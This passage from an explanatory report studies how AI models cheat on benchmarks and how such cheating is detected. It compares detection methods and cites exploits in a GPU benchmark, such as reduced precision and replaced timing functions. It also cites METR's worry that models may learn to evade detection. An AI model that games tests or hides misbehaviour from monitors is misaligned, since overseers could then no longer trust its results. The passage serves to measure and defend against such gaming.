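| Implausible gain | Weak | Good | Good when scores have no upper limit |
| Record of actions | Weak | Shows how a loophole spread | Best |

Lynch and Rosenfeld compared some of these methods directly and found that an LLM judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, while hidden tests added very little. That result concerns deliberate cheating, but extra tests can reveal many accidental errors, as they did on HumanEval.

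A drop in detected cheating is hard to interpret. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

### What case reports cannot show

Case reports show that a failure is possible, but they rarely give the number of answers without it. They also over-represent errors that attract attention. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture invites immediate scrutiny, whereas a false result about an obscure lemma might go unnoticed for years. The run of Lean kernel bugs in July and August 2026 may reflect better tools for finding bugs rather than a less reliable kernel. According to Lean's notes, GPT-5.6 Sol helped find one of the July bugs.

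*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark of GPU programs, flagged 589 submissions for exploits, or 14.5% of the total, using runtime checks and LLM-based code analysis. The most common exploit was reduced precision (259 cases), followed by replacing timing functions (134 cases). The true rate could be higher if the checks missed some exploits, or lower if they flagged legitimate programs.

The cheating rate among winning programs can differ from the rate among all submissions, even when the latter is measured accurately. If 14.5% of programs cheated independently of one another, a pool of ten would contain at least one cheat 79% of the time, and a program with a false 50-fold speedup would probably win. Cheats are likely to cluster on tasks with loopholes, which would lower the 79% figure. To find the rate for a particular system, its operators have to audit the winning answers it submits.
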